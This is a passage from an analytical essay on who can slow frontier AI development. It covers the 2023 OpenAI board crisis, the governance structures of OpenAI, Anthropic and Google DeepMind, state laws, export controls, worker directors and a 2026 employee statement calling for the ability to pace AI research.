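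An employee could therefore sign a letter for Altman's return and still distrust him. No one can say how many of the other signatories also distrusted him, because nobody asked them in private at the time.

Almost everyone with shares had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which employees could sell shares to investors, at a company valuation of about $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he returned. This is good evidence that staff had a financial motive, but weaker evidence that they acted on it. Sutskever said that he was not worried about his equity that weekend, although his holding was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. Financial motives are also hard to separate from fear for the company, because employees would have lost their savings, jobs and research if it had collapsed.

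Some people may have signed because they were afraid not to. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Both were defending their own decision to remove him, and neither could know what most of the staff were thinking. But staff probably did feel some pressure, because once several hundred people had signed, colleagues could see whose names were missing. Anyone who expected Altman to win also had an obvious reason to join, so the last hundred signatures are much weaker evidence of conviction than the first hundred.

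Sutskever misjudged how employees would react. When a lawyer asked whether he had expected them to cheer, he said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

### After Altman's return

Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry that Altman had accepted, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. In March 2024 the company announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board with three new directors. The New Yorker found that the investigators released no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman has said that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputes this.

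The employees had just forced out most of the board, but they did not get the report they expected from the inquiry. They had stayed united while they had one urgent demand they could all support. They had made no comparable threat over the inquiry, and with Altman back in charge they had no obvious moment to make one.

Murati testified that after the crisis Altman kept putting off important decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear, Antena 3 reported. She and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024.

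The new board may also have been less able to judge safety questions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, told the court that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. This is only one person's opinion, but the board's safety experience matters for release pace because the board is supposed to supervise launches. The chief executive also had more power than on 16 November, because his main critics on the board had gone and any future director considering dismissing him would remember what had happened to those critics.

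### Does a board need its staff first?

OpenAI's directors had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but almost the whole staff refused to work under the replacement, and the directors gave way in less than a week. Many people have concluded that a board's legal power over a chief executive depends on the staff's willingness to accept its use, so a board that wants restraint has to win the employees over before it acts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, similarly describes directors who came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

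Winning support in advance is hard, because the directors would have had to share their concerns with people who might have told Altman. He could then have rallied his own supporters, or tried to change the board while he still had a seat on it. Sutskever kept the memo secret for this reason. The secrecy let the directors act by surprise on Friday, but it also left them with few allies by Monday. They might have done better by securing Murati's public backing before the dismissal and publishing a fuller account of their reasons immediately afterwards, though nobody can know whether that would have been enough.

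This board may also have simply been bad at the job. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He also regretted relying on second-hand information. His memo had suggested witnesses for the directors to speak to, but he knew of nobody who had followed this up. A better prepared board might have had a permanent successor ready, warned Microsoft and given the staff specific examples. If these mistakes decided the outcome, other boards have less to fear from their employees than OpenAI's did.

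Investors and employees both wanted Altman reinstated, so it is hard to say which of them defeated the board. Investors were already pressing the directors on Saturday, but the directors still appointed Shear on Sunday. They gave way only after nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. The letter therefore probably made the difference, but it might not have done so without Microsoft's offer of jobs. That offer in turn would have meant little if the staff had been unwilling to accept it. OpenAI's staff have never had to revolt without investors' support, which would be a much harder test of their power.

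Employees were also on both sides of the dispute. The directors acted on complaints and screenshots from two of the most senior people in the company, so staff helped to remove Altman before they brought him back. Bringing him back took large numbers of staff, but a few people with access to the board were enough to start his dismissal. That fits Belfield's account of experts who persuade decision-makers better than his account of workers who bargain. But those few could not keep the support of the rest of the staff, whom they had not tried to persuade.

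### Was it a dispute about pace?

Most of the later testimony about Altman's dismissal concerns his honesty, although early press reports often described it as a fight over speed. Those reports cited his new products, his attempts to raise billions for a chip venture and staff worries about a research breakthrough. But Shear said at the time that the board supported commercialising OpenAI's models, which would be odd if the directors' main aim was to slow the company down.

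Honesty and pace overlap, though, because a board cannot supervise a launch it does not know about. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

One complaint concerned safety reviews. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed releases, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Sutskever's memo made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers had hired, told the court that a board could not tolerate such conduct even if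 the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer assumed the accusation was true. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

The directors therefore had reasons related to release pace, but they never asked the staff to choose between a faster OpenAI and a slower one. Employees who signed the letter were choosing between Altman and a board that had not explained itself, with their jobs and shares at stake. Someone who wanted every launch to wait for a full safety review could have signed it in good conscience. The case strongly supports the third step of the argument set out earlier, that staff support decides which leader prevails. It gives much weaker support to the idea that staff then have a say in the pace, because the signatories asked for no commitment on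 safety or release dates and Altman made none to them.

Employees have not revolted on anything like this scale against a chief executive for moving too fast. Such a revolt would lack most of the advantages that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. The chief executive would be its target and would not help time the letter. Investors would probably side with the company. Rival labs would gladly hire the employees who left, but usually to work at full speed, so threatening to leave would do less to slow development. The demand would also be harder to settle, because a promise to go more slowly has to be checked for months, whereas anyone can see whether a chief executive has returned.

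Such employees might, however, have the board on their side, which would be a considerable advantage. The directors in 2023 had the legal power to change the company's leadership but could not keep enough staff to run it. If even a third of the staff had publicly supported them, OpenAI could have kept going without Altman's return, and Microsoft could not have counted on hiring the whole team.

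## The case that only formal powers bind: boards, trusts, safety committees and law

OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority in November 2023 but still gave way to their staff within a week. This counts against the view that only formal powers bind.

Part of their case is that a right to block a launch lasts, whereas staff pressure depends on many people being angry at once, and that anger fades. Employees who wanted slower releases would have to organise again for every model, and Anthropic released new models twice within seven weeks in autumn 2026. Employees can also only make a launch harder, whereas someone with authority over releases can refuse it.

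In 2023, the OpenAI directors' only strong power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it put everybody's job and shares at risk. Holding back a single model is far less drastic, so staff would have less reason to revolt over it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since written down narrower powers like this. How firmly those powers bind depends largely on who can use and change them.

### OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

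In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. Employees and investors together owned around 47% of the company after the change, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported, but their shares give them no say in who sits on the board.

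The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the plan go ahead only after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, thinks the most important one is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. In the earlier bargaining model, this means they should leave out most of D, the cost of a delay. A director could still argue that the mission itself needs revenue.

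Unlike an internal policy, these concessions have an outside enforcer. Delaware's attorney general said in a statement that the new structure requires "primacy for safety and security" and called holding OpenAI to its responsibilities an "ongoing duty" (Delaware News, 2025).

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's, holds the power to stop a launch. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had criticised OpenAI's first restructuring plan, summarises the terms as allowing the committee's four members to block a model's release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also lists halting a release among the Foundation's rights. On paper, this is the clearest authority at any of the three companies to stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes.

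It is less clear how independent the people holding this power are. Transformer found that the two boards were virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Sam Altman, who is one of them. The exception to the overlap is Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and stay off the company's. A board can normally change who sits on its committees, so the other directors might be able to remove an obstructive member, although two attorneys general would probably ask for an explanation.

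The internal Safety Advisory Group acts earlier in the process and has less power, since OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation. But the committee cannot test every model itself, so it relies on the advisory group, and the staff who report to that group, to say when a test has gone badly or has not been run. If managers kept a problem from the committee, its veto would be of little use for that launch.

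OpenAI has delayed models under its safety rules, including GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Managers announced both decisions themselves, and there is no public record of the safety committee overruling them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the managers knew what the committee would refuse or the committee has never had to disagree with them.

### Anthropic's trust, its founders and a vote for staff

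Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trustees have no direct power over a model or over Dario Amodei, the chief executive. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust can elect and remove its own directors, but only the board can dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who wanted to stop a launch would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to outvote the others. The trust's directors hold four of the seven seats, so if one of them sided with management, the trust's side would lose four to three.

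The trustees' backgrounds may matter as well. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat is empty. All four are experienced, but none has made a career in AI safety. This is roughly what thezvi means by calling the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

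The founders' power comes from another single share, which Anthropic described in its October 2026 filing. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the holding company.

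Before the filing, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, relayed a warning from Harvard Law about investors' influence. The new structure addresses that concern for ordinary votes, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Much of the protection is therefore against outside pressure to move faster. If the founders themselves wanted to go faster, only the trust's directors could stop them.

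KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic has used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominations and governance committee.

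Anthropic's employees also have an unusual formal vote. The company created a class of shares for staff other than the co-founders, with votes on a few special matters and no claim on profits. Before the shares were created, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. According to Thezvi, the votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity, so they favour people with large early holdings. The votes expire when the founders' share does.

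On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the staff vote matters most when the founders and trustees disagree. Staff could protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders, or they could help remove the main internal check on the chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did by other means. Either way, staff could not propose a slower launch themselves.

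### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures. The promise remained in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

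In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote its policy and removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

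Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
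- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Both conditions are unusual. Neither is met in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is when keeping a promise to pause would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the choice with the company.

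The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what follows for development and deployment. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models are already just as dangerous. This is a real check on an argument that is especially tempting in a race. But the board and the trust approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and not every model gets its own.

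The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. These rules prevent secret changes, but they don't stop the company from weakening the policy. A company that can rewrite its own rule when the rule becomes burdensome has made a weak commitment, even if it follows every procedure for changing it. The policy still creates records and reviews that would embarrass a company that ignored them. It therefore goes too far to conclude from the February rewrite that labs' safety commitments are worthless, as some critics did, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

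On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Less than two weeks later, the company delayed its next pretraining run, though no published rule forced it to. So a lab can slow down without a formal power. But if the chief executive does not want to slow down, a personal promise gives nobody else the right to insist.

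### Google DeepMind as a unit of Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The lab has no trust, no outside shareholders and no independent board that could refuse a launch. Alphabet's executives can overrule or replace the lab's leaders, and Alphabet's board oversees a business that also includes search, advertising and cloud computing.

Outside investors have little power over Alphabet. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) names Google among the prominent companies that went public with more than one class of shares, which leaves insiders with most of the votes. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's founders have similar control over ordinary votes, but Anthropic has a trust that elects a majority of its directors, and Alphabet does not.

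When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders secured a promise of an ethics board, and they later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that those talks had failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team.

Google has a safety framework under which the company's own councils review models that reach certain warning thresholds. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published the model card, which describes the model's safety testing.

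Alphabet's advertising income means it could afford to delay a DeepMind model more easily than a lab that depends on income from its latest release. But Alphabet's leaders would make that decision, and a DeepMind researcher who objects has no separate body to appeal to.

### State laws on release and reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

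New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

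These laws mostly regulate what companies disclose and whether they follow their own procedures. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version the governor agreed to sign left out that ban.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble with other regulators would probably worry it more than the fine.

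California's requirement that developers comply with their published frameworks could turn a voluntary promise into a legal one. But Anthropic handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, according to its scaling policy, so breaking a promise in that policy would not necessarily break state law. A developer may also change its legal framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

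The laws affect what other people know more than they affect the launch date. An employee who sees managers skip a test can now compare their conduct with a public document and, in some circumstances, report it to the state with whistleblower protection.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The federal government has shown that it can take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both that night, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

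The order concerned foreigners, but every customer lost access, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export".

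The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added safeguards in the meantime. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter withdrawing the controls, which refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled technology reaches people who should not have it.

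The best evidence for the view that only formal powers bind is a single government order that removed two leading models from sale within hours. The company accepted the order, though it disagreed with how the government had acted. No threat to resign has had a comparable effect.

The order was still a poor tool for slowing AI development. It restricted who could use two finished models, and no published account suggests that it interrupted the training of the next ones. The officials who imposed it could also lift it, and did within three weeks. They could use such a power for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic accepted in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable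 5* (2026).

No such statute exists. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to leading models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI nevertheless limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that the result works like licensing. If so, officials can delay a release, but neither the company nor its employees can know in advance what standard a model has to meet.

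### Where employees already have a written role

Anthropic's scaling policy lets employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. The possible recipients must include an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the complaint is about that officer, a board member. The company must investigate promptly and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

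The procedure does not stop a launch during the investigation, so an employee who complains a week before release may not be proved right until a month after it.

Staff also comment on Risk Reports. Specialists draft a report, colleagues look for weak points, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and the scaling officer. After those two decide, they send the comments to the board and the trust. Directors can therefore read employees' objections, a channel that OpenAI's staff and directors badly lacked in 2023. In most cases, though, they read them after the decision.

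Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the full, unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 people, under 4% of its workforce, while the rest of the cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some details. That is reasonable, but it means fewer people can tell whether the company has left out something important.

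Staff also play a less visible role, recorded in system cards, the documents that labs publish with a model to describe its testing. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 of the heaviest users of its coding tool about whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. None thought it could, and Anthropic used the answers in deciding that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

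Judgements like these may become more important as standard tests stop distinguishing between models. Under the current policy, a finding that a model could replace the company's researchers would trigger outside review of heavily redacted reports, and could also trigger the conditional promises to delay. But the company chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers. The people it asks own shares whose value depends on its products, so even an honest employee might hesitate to give an answer that would delay a launch.

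At OpenAI, staff who escalate concerns or run evaluations have no vote on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation unless they belong to the group.

### A staff seat on the board

A more ambitious proposal, recommended in the Brookings essay on researchers' leverage, is to let employees elect a director. This would be legally straightforward. Anthropic's charter already lets the holder of one special share choose four directors, and a similar share could let employees choose one. At OpenAI, the Foundation could agree to appoint the person staff elected.

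A director elected by employees would hear about major launches in advance and could question the chief executive in person. But on a board of seven, that director's vote would decide the outcome only if the other six were split evenly. The director would also owe a duty to the company as a whole and would have to keep most board business confidential, so could tell employees little about the next model. And if most employees were as attached to their chief executive as OpenAI's seemed to be, they might well elect someone who wanted to go faster.

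Germany has decades of experience with worker directors. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors the managers. In companies with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In those with more than 2,000, they elect half, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties.

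Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) used a change in German law to measure what worker directors achieve in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. A reform then exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but existing ones had to keep their worker directors. Firms founded just before and just after the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so a lasting difference between them probably came from the rule. To check for other differences between firms founded before and after that date, the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

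They found no effect on wages, even in firms that had more freedom to set them. Workers' share of the firm's income did not change either. Worker directors did not deter investment, although some economists had predicted they would. If anything, firms that had them built up more capital.

The study's design is strong because a firm's date of incorporation, not its own choice, determined whether it had worker directors. The findings have more limited relevance to a frontier lab, because most of the firms were small and the study measured pay and investment, not anything like a launch date. Germany also has industry-wide wage agreements that leave boards less to decide about pay, whereas a lab's board or safety committee may have to decide directly whether to release a model.

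Even so, the result should lower expectations of worker directors. Workers' most obvious common interest is pay, and giving them a third of board seats did not change it. Employees are less united over release pace, and a single seat on a lab's board would give them less than half that share of the votes. The findings on capital also don't suggest that worker directors would resist a company's growth.

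Employees in Germany also elect works councils at their workplaces. Managers must consult these councils on many subjects and get their consent on some, including technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts interpret that category broadly, so a council could delay some forms of internal deployment. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council stop staff from using ChatGPT, because they used it through private accounts that the employer could not see.

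A works council cannot veto what the company sells to the public. US companies would also have trouble copying the model, because US labour law restricts bodies that an employer sets up or supports to deal with staff over working conditions. A council that dealt only with safety evidence might avoid this restriction, but it would be much closer to an advisory panel.

### Staff pressure and formal powers compared

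The table compares these powers as of early December 2026. The speeds are rough estimates, except the one for export controls. "Delayed a model" covers only cases on the public record, and a committee may have caused delays that outsiders don't know about.

| Power | What it can stop | How fast | Who can remove or weaken it | Has it delayed a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pressure | Potentially training, internal use or release, if enough key people refuse to work | Days in a crisis, otherwise months | Nobody formally; management can divide, replace or outbid staff | No known case of staff forcing a delay on unwilling managers |
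| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A release | Days, if it has the evidence | The Foundation's board may change its members; the attorneys general can object | No known case of it overruling management |
| OpenAI Foundation's power over directors | Any company decision, through new directors | Days to weeks | Changes to the structure, under the eye of two attorneys general | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and safety framework | Further development, internal use or release | Days to weeks | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra, with management's agreement |
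| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Any company decision, through its four directors | Weeks or longer | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | No |
| Anthropic founders' controlling share | Shareholder proposals and the election of three directors; no direct power over a launch | At a shareholder vote | Lapses when too few founders remain | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Training or release, mainly under two narrow conditions | Days to months | The board, after consulting the trust | No known case under the current version |
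| Alphabet's management and board | Any DeepMind project or release | Days | The co-founders, through their votes | No known case of the board doing so |
| State laws | No release directly; they penalise missing or false disclosures | Months | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | No |
| Federal export controls | Access by foreign nationals, and in practice by everyone | Hours | The Commerce Department, Congress or the courts | Yes: two Anthropic models, for nearly three weeks |

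## Do employees want a slower pace?

Staff pressure can slow a lab only if enough employees want it to go slower. OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they could act together, but their letter was about who should run the company. More direct evidence of employees' views on pace comes from a statement that over a thousand of them signed in July 2026, and from press reports that autumn of arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

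### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the means for them all to slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical tools and forms of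 governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" AI development once it is automated.

The employees asked for the means to slow development later. They did not ask any lab to slow down in July, or name a capability level at which one should. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. The request also concerns AI systems that do AI research, so it applies to training and internal use more than to release pace, and a lab could support it in full without delaying its next product launch.

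The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290. By early October, Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had put the count at 1,386, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues that autumn for what it called mishandling sensitive information, an explanation they dispute.

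akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anthropic supplied 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

Seventy people added personal comments, and their reasons for signing were quite different. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

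Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some of the comments come close to asking for one, so he isn't describing everybody. But only about 6% of the signatories commented, and those with strong views were probably more likely to do so.

The letter's modest wording helps explain why so many employees signed it. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired the letter for going about as far as it could without losing signatures. People could sign it whether they wanted to slow down now, in two years or only in an emergency. The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees wanted to prepare for a slowdown, but not how many wanted one.

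### Was it pressure on management?

A petition usually works by showing managers how many of their staff object to something, but many of the managers had signed this one. They included Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The chief scientist of Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind also signed.

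Sam Altman did not sign the petition, according to Avaz's *Da li će mašine sve preuzeti, dramatično upozorenje osnivača OpenAI*. But he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic announced that it supported the petition and pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely" (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

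In the earlier bargaining model, management gives way when p × n × L is greater than D. The signatories threatened no action if refused, so p was zero. They also asked nothing of their employers, so there was no D. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the statement is better understood as staff and management lobbying the government together.

The signatories' request may even have suited the companies. A lab that worries about losing ground has reason to want rules that bind its rivals too, and until those rules exist, its leaders can favour slowing down without doing so. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, points out that neither lab needs the federal government's approval to slow its own work, and that both went on training more powerful systems. The signatories' answer was that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

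The statement could still strengthen later pressure, partly because some of the people who signed it are among the hardest to replace. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. OpenAI's signatories included its technical lead for pretraining data and its lead for pretraining systems.

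The statement also showed employees what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Employees who are privately worried about the pace may keep quiet if they think they are alone. After July, they could look up which colleagues, and sometimes which bosses, had put a similar worry in writing.

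### 3% in 2026 and 97% in 2023

Andrew Trask divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi reproduces the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, so the counts may include a few mentions in the comments. The DeepMind row probably compares signatories from all of Google with the headcount of DeepMind alone, so the lab's true share may be lower. LinkedIn profiles can also be out of date, though the figure for Anthropic is close to the 5,300 employees in the company's filing.

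Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. With 1,386 signatures, that would mean a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Trask's three companies alone have about 26,000 employees, and the signatories would be only around 5% of them even if they all worked there. Wang may have had a narrower group in mind, such as technical staff.

Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which may have made staff more comfortable signing. The company also attracts people who are already worried about AI. The signatures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

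In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. People had very different reasons for signing or not signing the two letters, so comparing this figure with the 3.3% doesn't show how much employees care about the pace of AI relative to their chief executive.

In 2023 signing was a way to save everyone's job and shares, and a missing name stood out. In 2026 nothing would happen to an employee who ignored the petition, and nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, so nobody could tell for certain who hadn't signed. OpenAI had also grown more than tenfold, and many of its newer employees probably do work that has little to do with training models.

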